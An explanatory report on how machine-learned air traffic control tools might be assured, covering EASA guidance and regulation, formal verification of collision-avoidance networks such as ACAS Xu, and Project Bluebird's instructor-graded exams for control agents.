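To move the network to the control centre, engineers remove the parts needed only for training and convert the rest to run on the operational computers. They may round some numbers so that it runs faster. Rounding could turn an estimate of 0.501 into 0.499 and so drop a pair below a threshold of 0.5. The company therefore sets a tolerance in advance, repeats the test set on the converted network and explains any differences. EASA's existing hardware guidance does not cover the peculiarities of graphics processors, which run many neural networks, so a company that uses them has less guidance to follow.

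The company then confirms that the verification was complete. EASA wants the performance results to cover all pairs of parameters in the operational design domain. If the company splits each of the eight parameters into five bands, there are 28 pairs of parameters with 25 combinations each, or 700 in all. Covering all 700 is manageable and would expose a network that performs badly for heavy jets in strong winds, but it could miss one that does so only when the crossing angle is also narrow.

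To monitor the tool in service, the company decides which data to record, what to measure, and what results should trigger an investigation. Recordings can reveal distribution shift, for example if new aircraft types start climbing faster than any in the training data. They can also show a slow decline in performance before it causes an incident. Missed conflicts are still hard to count because controllers will have resolved most of them, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if the controllers had not acted.

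Some of this evidence may remain incomplete because nobody can fully explain the network. EASA anticipates this and expects developers to address the remaining risk by adding protection around the learned component.

### What MLEAP could show about data, generalisation and robustness

Many of these steps depend on questions that researchers had not settled when EASA wrote its objectives, such as how to show that a data set is complete or that a network will do as well next year as it did in testing. EASA managed a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical answers. The project ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with about €1.5 million from the EU, according to EASA's slides. Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried it out, and EASA has published their final report.

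The interim results included several methods for assessing the completeness of data, but no general test. EASA concluded from them that developers must assess completeness case by case, with more than one method, and that this usually takes extensive expert work and judgement.

In one simple method, developers divide the operational design domain into boxes and count the data points in each. Eight parameters with five bands each give 5⁸, or 390,625, boxes. A million recorded pairs of jets would average between two and three per box, but real traffic clusters on busy routes and at common altitudes, so a large share of the boxes would be empty. An expert has to determine which boxes are empty because no aircraft can fly that way and which are empty because the situation is rare, since the count is zero in both cases.

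MLEAP also looked at principal component analysis, a technique that reduces many parameters to a two- or three-dimensional plot. Clusters and blank areas in the plot can point to missing data. But reducing eight dimensions to two can also hide a gap, because points that were far apart may overlap in the plot and fill it. Other methods look for unusually complex regions of the data, or check whether the training and test sets are similar.

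Completeness can also conflict with representativeness, which means that situations occur in the data in the same proportions as in real traffic. A complete data set for the detector needs plenty of conflicts near thunderstorms, even though such conflicts are rare in real traffic. If the company adds more storms to the test set, it learns more about how the detector performs near them, but it has to reweight the results to get the overall failure rate.

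The evidence on generalisation, which means performing well on new data, was weaker. EASA asks developers for a guaranteed limit on the gap between errors in development and errors in service. EASA concedes in its 2024 paper that for neural networks the known mathematical limits are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data. Developers can get tighter limits from a large separate test set, if they can obtain one. EASA left MLEAP to refine this objective.

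EASA also looked to the project for better ways to show robustness, meaning acceptable performance in adverse conditions. Its paper describes mathematical proof as promising, but limited so far to small regions around particular inputs. Testing can cover more kinds of situation, but only those somebody chooses. In September 2026, EASA described MLEAP's subjects as central to making assurance feasible, and said the project had addressed methods and tools for all of them. A method for measuring robustness is useful, but somebody still has to decide how robust a ten-minute conflict warning needs to be.

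### What is law and what is guidance in December 2026

A company that wants to sell the detector in Europe will find much more guidance on machine learning than law.

| Document | Status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation (EU) 2017/373, on air traffic services | In force | Air traffic service providers |
| AI Act, Article 108, extended in July 2026 | In force | The European Commission, when it writes aviation rules |
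| NPA 2025-07, EASA's first proposal on AI | Proposal | Nobody yet |
| EASA's second proposal, for individual areas of aviation | Planned for 2026 | Nobody yet |
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | Published guidance | Nobody, though EASA can apply it in individual projects |
| Concept Paper, proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Nobody |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft industry standard | Nobody |

Aviation's general rules already apply to machine-learning tools, but they don't specify how a provider should judge a training set. Under Regulation 2017/373, a provider that changes its equipment, software or procedures must assess the safety of the change and specify how it will monitor the results. The competent authority then approves the change. Separate European rules from 2023 cover the certification of ground equipment and the approval of the companies that design it.

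The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, data governance and human oversight. For aviation, Article 108 instead requires the Commission to take those requirements into account when it writes rules for AI systems that are safety components. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, extended that duty to seven more articles of the EU's basic aviation law. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a commentary that includes the text of the regulation, describes this as a technical correction that leaves aviation's existing authorities and approval procedures unchanged.

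EASA is drafting the rules that would follow from this duty. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes general specifications for tools at AI levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would fit the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. The second proposal matters more for air traffic control. EASA's plan for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists Regulation 2017/373 and the rules on ground equipment among the laws to amend. EASA's September 2026 list of its recent work on AI included the first proposal but not the second.

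The concept papers let companies see what EASA will probably ask for. EASA says Issue 02 is neither definitive nor detailed guidance, but the agency can cite it in individual approval projects. EASA published the proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The proposal adds reinforcement learning, AI based on written logic and knowledge, and the advanced automation of Level 3.

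ED-324 has missed its June 2026 target. The committee had about 1,800 comments to resolve after its first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists the standard as under development. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's page, gives a target of 31 December 2026, with a meeting scheduled for 7 December. Supporting material and worked examples are due in mid-2027. Publication will not make the standard compulsory, but regulators often accept such standards as a way of meeting their rules, and EASA has said it expects to draw on this one.

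### The objection that a good process gives no failure rate

Completing a list of steps does not establish how often a tool will be wrong. Two companies could follow every step above and build detectors that differ a hundredfold in how many conflicts they miss. For ordinary software, regulators can at least cite decades in which careful development coincided with few serious failures, but EASA acknowledges that experience with its guidance for learned components is still limited. Good documentation does not guarantee that even ordinary software will work correctly. NATS had put the handling of duplicate waypoint codes in writing, but the manufacturer left it out.

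In partial reply, supporters of the process view can fairly point out that regulators do not demand a measured failure rate for conventional flight-data software either, and that it would be odd to reject a learned tool for lacking evidence its predecessor never had. The committee also keeps learned components out of the most critical uses, which limits the damage a mistake could do.

EASA's process does produce an estimated failure rate when the safety assessment needs one. Suppose the detector's test set contains 20,000 conflicts and the network misses 40, or 0.2%. To allow for differences between testing and service, the company assumes a miss rate of 0.5%. If two conflicts an hour arise in a sector, the detector will miss about one every 100 hours. Ordinary code that separately flags jets on a direct collision course might catch half of these misses, leaving one every 200 hours. The safety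 assessment then has to show that the controller and the remaining layers of protection can handle misses at that rate.

But this rate is an average, as EASA points out. If 300 of the 20,000 conflicts were near thunderstorms, and 30 of the 40 misses were among them, the detector would miss 10% of conflicts near storms and 0.05% elsewhere, a rate about 200 times higher near storms. EASA tells developers to look for such regions and either fix the problem or restrict the tool's use. Developers can easily find this region if weather is one of the parameters in the operational design domain. Otherwise, the 30 misses are scattered through the results with nothing obvious to connect them. The process is good at finding the kinds of weaknesses that somebody has thought to list, but it does little to find unforeseen ones.

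The estimate also weakens the comparison with ordinary software. SAE International and EUROCAE call a deployed model either correct or incorrect, but in the same presentation they describe safety in machine learning in terms of performance thresholds and accepted errors. A "correct" detector is therefore one that misses no more conflicts than its specification allows. Conventional detectors miss conflicts too, but engineers can more easily trace those misses to a cause. EASA says that connecting probabilities from machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs more research.

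The process view is most convincing for traffic forecasting and other planning tools. Their errors occur often enough that monitoring in service can show within months whether the estimated error rate was right, and there is usually time to correct them before they have serious effects. The process view is also a reasonable basis for accepting a conflict detector at SWAL 3 or 4, provided that controllers would in practice catch most of the conflicts it misses.

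This approach does not yet cover most of the learned tools that would tell controllers what to do. Most research networks that keep aircraft apart use reinforcement learning, which both Concept Paper Issue 02 and the first issue of ED-324 leave out. These networks learn from experience they generate in a simulator, so there is no set of labelled examples to check for completeness. Developers would have to justify the simulator and the reward instead. The committee's study of what ED-324 lacks for reinforcement learning is due on 30 June 2027.

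## The view that the network's behaviour should be proved

Researchers in formal verification want evidence that does not depend on which weaknesses somebody thought to test. A test shows what a network does for one input. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so even a million tests leave gaps in which the network could give a dangerous answer. A network with fixed weights is a mathematical formula, so researchers can prove statements about its behaviour for every input in a stated region. They can do this without understanding what the individual weights mean.

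### How to prove something about every input

Engineers first turn a safety requirement into limits on the network's inputs and outputs. Suppose a network scores a left turn, a right turn and no turn, and recommends the option with the highest score. It should never recommend turning left into an aircraft flying alongside. The input limits might require the other aircraft to be 5 to 8 nautical miles away, 80 to 100 degrees to the left, and flying within 5 degrees of the same heading. The engineers also describe a violation, which here is a left-turn score at least as high as the other two.

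A program called a verifier then searches for an input that meets all these conditions. If it finds one, the engineers can run this counterexample through the network themselves. If it proves that none exists, the requirement holds throughout the region. It may also run out of time and give no answer.

Many networks are built from weighted sums and a simple function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. A network with one input x and two ReLUs is enough to show how verifiers work:

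y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), with x anywhere between 0 and 2.

Suppose the requirement is that y stays below 1.5. The quickest method, interval bounds, tracks only the lowest and highest values each part can take. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. So y is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2, which is not enough to prove the requirement. The true range of y is 0 to 1, but the interval method overestimates it by ignoring that both parts depend on the same x. The first part reaches 2 only when x is 2, and the second part is then 1, so y is 1.

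The verifier can do better by splitting the problem at x = 1, where the second ReLU switches on, and keeping x in the formula:

- For x between 0 and 1, the second ReLU is zero, so y = x, which is at most 1.
- For x between 1 and 2, both ReLUs are on, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

In both cases y is below 1.5, which proves the requirement for every x in the range. Splitting alone would not have proved it, because interval bounds on the upper half still allow y to reach 2.

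A good verifier could avoid even this split. ReLU(x − 1) is at least x − 1, so y is at most x − (x − 1) = 1 over the whole range. The best current tools put straight-line limits like this one around each ReLU, adjust the lines to get the tightest result, and split only where that fails.

Splitting can require a great deal of computation. Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. However, many ReLUs cannot switch within a given region, and a verifier can treat those as fixed.

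### The ACAS Xu networks

An early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, is one of the most popular test cases for neural-network verifiers. Collision avoidance is the last layer of protection, separate from the controller's job of keeping aircraft miles apart. The system gives the drone's remote pilot one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak (1.5 degrees a second) or strong (3 degrees a second) turn to the left or right.

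Its designers originally used a table of scores rather than machine learning. They divided possible encounters into a fine grid and scored each possible piece of advice at each point, weighing the risk of a collision against the risk of unnecessary alerts. The table took up over 2 gigabytes, too much for current avionics, so researchers trained networks to imitate it, which reduced the storage to under 3 megabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the networks performed as well as the table in simulation.

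There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous pieces of advice and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Each has 300 ReLUs and produces five scores, one for each possible piece of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

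The networks are small enough to analyse, and their advice is urgent. The system starts working when the aircraft are about 10 nautical miles apart. At the highest speeds it allows for, two aircraft flying straight at each other would close that distance in 25 seconds.

### From hours to seconds

Katz and colleagues built their verifier, Reluplex, on the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. Reluplex starts with values that may break some of the ReLU rules and repairs them one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. Reluplex answered each of eight simple test queries within 93 seconds, while the best of five general-purpose solvers answered only three of them within four hours.

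They then checked ten properties that the ACAS Xu networks should have, some on one network and others on dozens. Of the 171 queries, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and 5 without an answer. The proofs were slow, averaging about 2 hours 40 minutes per network for the first property.

By July 2026 the same problems had become easy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the thirteen competing tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the 116-second limit per query, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. One of the three, PyRAT, proved the first property in under three seconds per network, though on much newer hardware.

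The table compares the results for seven of the ten properties. Ladner and colleagues number the queries without naming the properties, so the last column assumes that they kept the original order.

| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | Best tools, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" gets a good score if the intruder is distant and much slower | 41 proofs, 4 unanswered | 45 proofs |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option in similar conditions | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples | 6 proofs, 39 counterexamples |
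| The advice is never "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead (two properties) | 42 proofs each | 42 proofs and 3 counterexamples each |
| The advice is "strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 proof | 1 proof |
| The advice is never a strong turn if vertical separation is large | Unanswered | 1 counterexample |
| After "weak left" at large vertical separation, the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 counterexample | 1 counterexample |

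An unanswered query should not count as reassurance. Reluplex ran out of time on the query about strong turns in 2017, but the competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds, which showed that the property was false.

A counterexample does not always mean that the network is wrong. Katz and colleagues found 35 violations of the second property, but people later judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice, so a drone that is already turning may not receive "clear of conflict" immediately. The property therefore needed correcting, and a verifier cannot settle whether a property is the right one, because that is a question of validation.

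### Following the advice through a whole encounter

All ten properties concern a single piece of advice. A network could satisfy every one of them and still lead two aircraft into a collision through a series of turns that each look sensible. To rule this out, researchers have to use closed-loop verification, which also covers how the aircraft move in response and what the network advises next.

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) used a method for proving safety on two simplified systems of their own, inspired by early versions of the ACAS X family. One system gives pilots advice to climb or descend, and the other gives advice to turn. They divided all possible encounters into small cells and used a verifier to list every piece of advice that a network might give anywhere in each cell. Starting with every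 encounter at the edge of the system's range, they repeatedly calculated which cells the aircraft could reach one second later, until the set of reachable cells stopped changing. If that set never includes a near-collision, the system is safe under the stated assumptions.

This method deliberately overestimates where the aircraft could go, so its result is a proof when it succeeds, but it may fail only because the cells were too large.

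Both systems passed. The proof for the turning system took 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time, and guaranteed that the aircraft would stay at least 1,046 feet apart, where less than 500 feet counted as a near-collision. But the proof assumed fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second, and it failed when the researchers made the speeds equal or when the aircraft turned at slightly different rates than expected. Retraining the networks to alert more readily fixed the turn-rate problem for differences of up to 0.2 degrees a second, but produced more alerts.

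Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested the ACAS Xu prototype over its full range of speeds. They worked backwards from near-collisions to see whether any could have started with the aircraft safely out of range. They rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid so that they only had to run the networks on a finite number of inputs. They then replayed any failure on the original networks without rounding.

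Bak and Tran usually found a near-collision in under a minute, even though they assumed that the sensors were perfect, the drone followed advice instantly and the intruder flew straight. In one case, the drone was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the networks turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision. At that moment the intruder passed directly behind the drone, so the angle giving its direction jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the failure.

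Simulation would have been a poor way to find some of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of random encounters, each with 1.5 million encounters, as in the prototype's original evaluation. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 near-collisions. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and were converging, the average was 0.07, so more than nine in ten batches contained none.

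This is strong evidence that a large number of successful simulations can miss real faults, but it does not show how often those faults would matter. In the near-collisions found in the same-altitude simulations, the intruder flew at about 590 knots and the drone at about 80 on average, which is probably an uncommon combination. A proof or counterexample shows what is possible, but a safety assessment must also account for how likely it is.

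Bak and Tran proved the system safe when the drone flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (roughly 590 to 710 knots), which is faster than an airliner cruises. The proof applies only to a version that rounds its inputs. The original networks could fail at 964 feet per second.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Critics can point out that a proof covers only the requirements it is set up to check. A proof that a network keeps aircraft separated would not reveal that the network issues an instruction every 16 seconds, as one of Carvell and colleagues' networks did.

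Verification researchers have two good replies. Closed-loop proofs need fewer requirements, because engineers can state the outcome they want to avoid, such as two aircraft passing within 500 feet, instead of listing the right advice for each situation. Engineers can also use an older system as the specification. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes work that checked whether the ACAS Xu networks preserved the structure of the advice in the original table. This would catch many departures from the table without a separate requirement for each. But a network that learned conflict resolution by trial and error in a simulator has no original table to be checked against, and where a table does exist, it could be wrong.

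### Wrong sensor data and late pilots

A proof of how a network responds to its inputs doesn't show that those inputs are correct. Researchers can allow for modest errors by proving the property for every position that the true one might be mistaken for. Julian and Kochenderfer tried this for position errors of up to 5% of the distance between the aircraft. The calculation took about a hundred times as long, and they could not prove the turning system safe. In many cells, the system might advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, so it could keep reversing until the aircraft nearly collided. They suggested penalising reversals more heavily or adding a rule to prevent them.

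This reply works only for errors within a stated limit. A faulty transponder or a false satellite signal can make an aircraft appear miles from its true position, and no useful proof could allow for every such error. The system would need some other way to detect incorrect data, such as a runtime monitor.

Julian and Kochenderfer found that the climb-and-descend system could similarly lead to many near-collisions when pilots responded up to three seconds late. The network would advise a descent while the pilot was still following earlier advice to climb, and would then reverse its advice. When they added a rule that blocked a second reversal, the proof succeeded. By attempting the proof, they found a specific fault and confirmed the repair, which they could not have done with a failure rate.

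But three seconds is short. Pilots in the incidents that Aveneau and colleagues studied took about five seconds to respond on average, and sometimes did not respond at all. Researchers can repeat the proof with a longer delay, but it will eventually fail, because advice cannot help a pilot who never follows it. The best they can do is state the longest delay for which the proof holds, so that safety assessors can estimate how often pilots exceed it.

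### Networks too large to verify

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that formal verification becomes intractable for networks with more than a few thousand neurons, but this is out of date as a general limit. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties that the organisers set for an image-recognition network with 138 million parameters. Those properties concerned whether small changes to a particular image, in some cases to a single pixel, could change the network's answer, which is a much narrower question than whether a network is safe throughout an encounter.

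The difficulty therefore depends on the type of network and the range of inputs as well as on size. A wide range of inputs lets more ReLUs switch. For another test, the organisers included many queries that had previously been hard or impossible for α,β-CROWN to answer. The networks were image classifiers trained to resist small changes in their inputs, and the tool answered 38 of the 60 queries.

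Transformers, the type of network that Aziz and Wei trained to separate aircraft, are also hard to verify. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties of the two very small transformers used in the competition. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. That result deserves caution because the test's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, so the test could not reliably expose a false proof. ACT also received penalties for ten answers on other tests.

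Verification researchers reply that engineers can make networks easier to verify by keeping them small, as the ACAS Xu designers did, or by training them so that small changes in the input have little effect on the output. Such training can reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list a network that classified 84% of images correctly after being trained to withstand small changes to them. The same design classified 57% correctly when trained to withstand changes four times as large.

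Bak and Tran's rounding method works for networks of any size because it only runs them, but they must have few inputs. If an encounter with one other aircraft involves four inputs and engineers round each to 50 possible values, there are 6.25 million combinations to check. With three other aircraft, there are about 2 × 10²⁰.

### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

A proof can also fail because computers round numbers. Most verifiers model the network's arithmetic as exact, but the deployed network rounds after every step. If two scores are almost equal, rounding can reverse their order and change the advice. The verifier's own calculations can contain rounding errors too. Katz and colleagues reduced these errors in Reluplex but acknowledged that they could not guarantee its results.

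One of their results seems to have been wrong. They reported that 35 of the 36 networks they tested violated the second property. Those were probably the networks for a drone that is already turning. If so, the 2026 tools found counterexamples for only 34 of them and proved the property for the other two.

Ordinary programming mistakes are another risk. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools received at least one penalty for a wrong answer or a missing counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one penalty and over 3,000 correct answers, while NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 penalties.

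Researchers are working on several remedies. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of neural-network code with known answers, which developers can use to test whether verifiers handle the rounded arithmetic of real software. Engineers can also require a margin between scores larger than any possible rounding error. The most promising remedy is for each verifier to output a proof that a much simpler program can check, so that nobody has to trust the verifier. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a longer-term goal for the competition, which does not yet require it.

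### What this could offer controllers

None of the tests that Ladner and colleagues describe involves a ground-based tool for resolving conflicts, and little or no published work seems to prove that a network in such a tool is safe. The ACAS Xu results are encouraging for small networks that handle one pair of aircraft, but a controller's tool may have to consider a dozen aircraft over ten minutes, with uncertain climb rates and wind.

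Some narrower proofs look feasible now, such as a proof that a small network never recommends turning towards a nearby aircraft on a parallel course, or that ordinary surveillance errors cannot reverse its recommendation in certain common situations. The competition's new format for writing requirements, VNN-LIB 2.0, can also describe several networks at once, which could help engineers check that a network still gives the same recommendations after they convert it to run on a control centre's computers.

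Closed-loop proof would be much harder, because the controller stands between the network and the pilot. A controller may accept a recommendation within seconds or much later, change it, or ignore it. Researchers would have to set limits on these responses before they could calculate where the aircraft might go. With realistic limits, the aircraft could probably reach so many positions that the proof would fail. Stricter limits could allow the proof to succeed, but somebody would still have to show that controllers in a busy sector stay within them.

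## The view that a tool should be examined as trainee controllers are

A proof needs requirements expressed as numerical limits, and nobody has written down everything that controllers mean by good control in that form. Instructors can still recognise good control when they see it, and aviation already relies on their judgement. Trainee controllers don't have to prove that they will never make a mistake. They control simulated traffic while instructors watch, and eventually get a licence because enough qualified people have seen them do the job well.

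Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, aims to examine software in much the same way. Its programs, called agents, each control the traffic in a simulated sector alone.

Carvell and colleagues argue that automated decision-making in air traffic control still seems distant after half a century of research partly because researchers have been working on a different problem. Many studies let a program change only the aircraft's speeds, or keep all the traffic at one altitude, and then count losses of separation. A program could score perfectly on such a test with plans that any instructor would fail. Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, add that automated checks, including formal proof, cannot capture the judgements trained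 controllers make about a particular situation. They conclude that qualified controllers have to watch the agents work.

### Machine Basic Training

Trainees at NATS start with a five-month Basic course, which they must pass before advanced training. Training takes about three years in total, according to Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers*. In the Basic course, trainees practise on about 30 simulator exercises in an invented sector called Medway. British regulations set the course's content, including 39 objectives, such as identifying separation problems, that instructors assess through practical work.

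Carvell and colleagues spent a year adapting the course for software, helped by 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, and call the result Machine Basic Training. They turned the objectives into a more detailed list of behaviours and left out 22 of those. For example, the agents do not speak to pilots, so the exam does not test whether they would catch a wrong readback. The agents also do not negotiate with neighbouring sectors, and the researchers can switch off the wind for an agent that cannot handle it.

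Human trainees get grades in six competencies. Machine Basic Training leaves out communication and human factors (such as a trainee's resilience after a mistake) and keeps the other four:

- **Safety:** keeping aircraft separated, and making sure they would stay separated if no further instructions followed.
- **Controlling:** giving accurate and timely turns, climbs and descents that suit each aircraft's performance.
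- **Planning:** spotting conflicts early and preparing for later traffic.
- **Coordination:** delivering each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed place and height.

Developers can run their agents on the practice exercises as often as they like. The exam consists of three 30-minute exercises that the project holds back, as NATS does with its trainees. An instructor watches each run, gives every competency one of four grades, from "fully achieved" to "not achieved", and writes a report justifying the grades. A certified assessor then considers the three reports together and marks each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. An agent must be satisfactory in all four competencies to pass.

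There is no fixed pass mark. The assessor will usually forgive a small, isolated error, but may fail a candidate who repeats errors or has a flaw in technique. Safety is graded more strictly, and a single perceived error often lowers the grade severely.

### How far instructors agree

An exam that relies on judgement is unfair, and not very informative, if the result depends on the examiner. To test whether it did, Carvell and colleagues replayed 19 half-hour runs, some by human trainees and some by agents, and at least seven instructors scored each run independently.

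The researchers measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two instructors rank the runs in the same order and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. The average was 0.59. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across a whole panel on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64. W adds little information here, because with seven instructors an average correlation of 0.59 implies a W of about 0.65. Both figures were clearly higher than those the researchers got by shuffling the scores at random.

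Carvell and colleagues describe the agreement as strong, but 0.59 seems moderate. One instructor's ranking would account for only about a third of the variation in another's. Two instructors could also rank the runs identically and still disagree about which deserved to pass. The written reports and the separate assessor probably reduce this problem, but the study did not test whether different assessors would reach the same final decision.

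The instructors scored agents about as consistently as they scored trainees. This is encouraging, because they could easily have disagreed more about software that controls traffic in an unfamiliar style.

### Hawk and Falcon

The project has published exam results for two agents, neither of which is machine-learned. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules that its developers based on training materials and interviews with experts. Falcon is an optimiser that represents each aircraft's plan as a series of waypoints and heights, then repeatedly adjusts the plans, searching for ones that are safe, efficient and end at the agreed exit. It runs a new search for each situation instead of applying anything learned from past traffic.

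| Agent and exam date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Both agents failed in January. Richard Cannon, who leads the research at NATS, told CANSO, the trade body for air traffic organisations, that the team had shortened how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with a real-time exam (*Exploring the potential of AI*). The agent then struggled with long-term planning. Cannon blamed a lack of processing power and said that the underlying design was sound. He may be right, but a controller could not use a good plan that arrived too late, so it was fair to count this limitation against the agent.

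The instructors' comments were specific enough for developers to act on. In January, three aircraft under Hawk's control missed their agreed exit heights, one by enough to involve two other sectors. The assessor noted that Hawk had not tried an orbit to give that aircraft time to lose height. The developers changed Hawk's rules to give exit heights more priority and to detect conflicts earlier. In August, every aircraft left at its agreed height.

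The improvement may look larger than it was. Carvell and colleagues refer to "the 3 summative exercises used to assess the agents", which suggests that Hawk took the same three exercises both times. If so, the developers had read detailed comments on Hawk's mistakes in those exercises before the second exam, so it was no longer fully hidden from them. EASA warns about this in its guidance on test data.

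### Why Hawk failed on safety

Neither agent seems to have failed because of a loss of separation. The assessor wrote that Falcon had none but did not ensure safety in multiple scenarios. The assessor noted that Hawk maintained separation throughout, but recorded one unsafe instruction and "six examples of failures to ensure separation". Carvell and colleagues do not say which round this comment came from.

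The difference between maintaining separation and ensuring it can depend on the order of two instructions. Suppose a jet at 30,000 feet needs to climb to 34,000, and another is coming the other way at 32,000. A careful controller turns both jets onto headings that will keep them at least 5 miles apart, listens to the readbacks, and only then clears the climb. A less careful controller clears the climb and gives the headings 20 seconds later. The jets may stay more than 5 miles apart in both cases, but in the second they are safe for those 20 seconds only if another radio call gets through. The assessor described Hawk's unsafe instruction as having "retrospective headings applied", which probably refers to this kind of mistake.

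The exam simulator would rarely expose such a plan by itself. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) note in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* that the training college's simulations leave out the usual uncertainty about how an aircraft will perform. A jet in the exam climbs at the rate the simulator's formulas predict, so a plan that works only at exactly that rate will succeed. An instructor can see that the plan would fail with a heavier jet or a slower pilot, but a count of separation losses would not show this.

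This is good evidence for the project's claim that the usual academic measures miss something important, but weaker evidence that only people can judge it. Keane and colleagues describe a "technical safety" measure that projects each aircraft forward with wide margins of uncertainty and checks whether separation would hold without further instructions. If the measure's results match the instructors' judgements, verification researchers could use it as the requirement they have lacked.

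Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk as close to passing, since it was satisfactory in three of the four competencies. But it fell short on safety, and trainees have to reach that standard after only five months.

### The learned agent has not taken the exam

By January 2026, the project had developed five agents that Pepper and colleagues call mature, at least one of which uses reinforcement learning. The exam rounds they report covered only the rules-based and optimisation-based agents. Agent Mallard is also rules-based. Kent, De Ath and colleagues designed it for future airspace with fixed routes (*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, 2026).

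The reinforcement-learning agent issued 81 instructions in half an hour to keep two aircraft apart. Carvell and colleagues trained one network to turn two aircraft that stayed at 30,000 feet, and another to make a single aircraft climb and descend. They left the task of combining turns, climbs and separation for later work. An exam candidate has to do all of these at once, so this version of the agent was not ready to take the exam.

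*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study about explaining an agent's decisions, states that the agent is still in simulation-based research. Its overview describes the agent as having completed Machine Basic Training and discusses a supervised trial with live traffic, but the case study presents this as a plausible near-future scenario. It also raises the question of whether the exam would need adapting for a learned agent, and the only agents it mentions as having been assessed are rules-based and optimisation-based.

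### How closely the simulator matches reality

The project runs the exam in its digital twin, a simulator that can imitate the training college's exercises and real airspace over England. The exam exercises contain conflicts that instructors designed by hand. If a simulated jet climbs too quickly, one of those conflicts may never arise, and an agent could get credit for avoiding it.

To check the exam exercises, Carvell and colleagues took records of trainees' runs on the college's simulator. They gave the twin the same starting positions and instructions, then compared where the aircraft went. Instructors suggested that an error of up to 2.5 nautical miles horizontally or 500 feet vertically, half of each separation minimum, was unlikely to change which aircraft were in conflict.

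| Exam exercise | Trainee runs compared | Aircraft within the limits | Average horizontal error | Average vertical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 100% | 0.25 nautical miles | 10 feet |
| 2 | 16 | 97.9% | 0.26 nautical miles | 32 feet |
| 3 | 12 | 92.1% | 0.17 nautical miles | 37 feet |

The limits are generous, because if two aircraft were each 2.5 miles off in opposite directions, the distance between them would be wrong by 5 miles, the whole separation minimum. But the average errors were about a tenth of the limits or less, and the researchers checked the outliers by hand to make sure no conflict had appeared or disappeared. They excluded aircraft that had received types of instruction the twin could not yet simulate. Pepper and colleagues made a similar comparison for 31 practice exercises and found average errors well within the limits in every one.

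This is convincing evidence that agents take nearly the same exam as trainees, but it does not show that the exam resembles real traffic, because the comparison is between two simulators.

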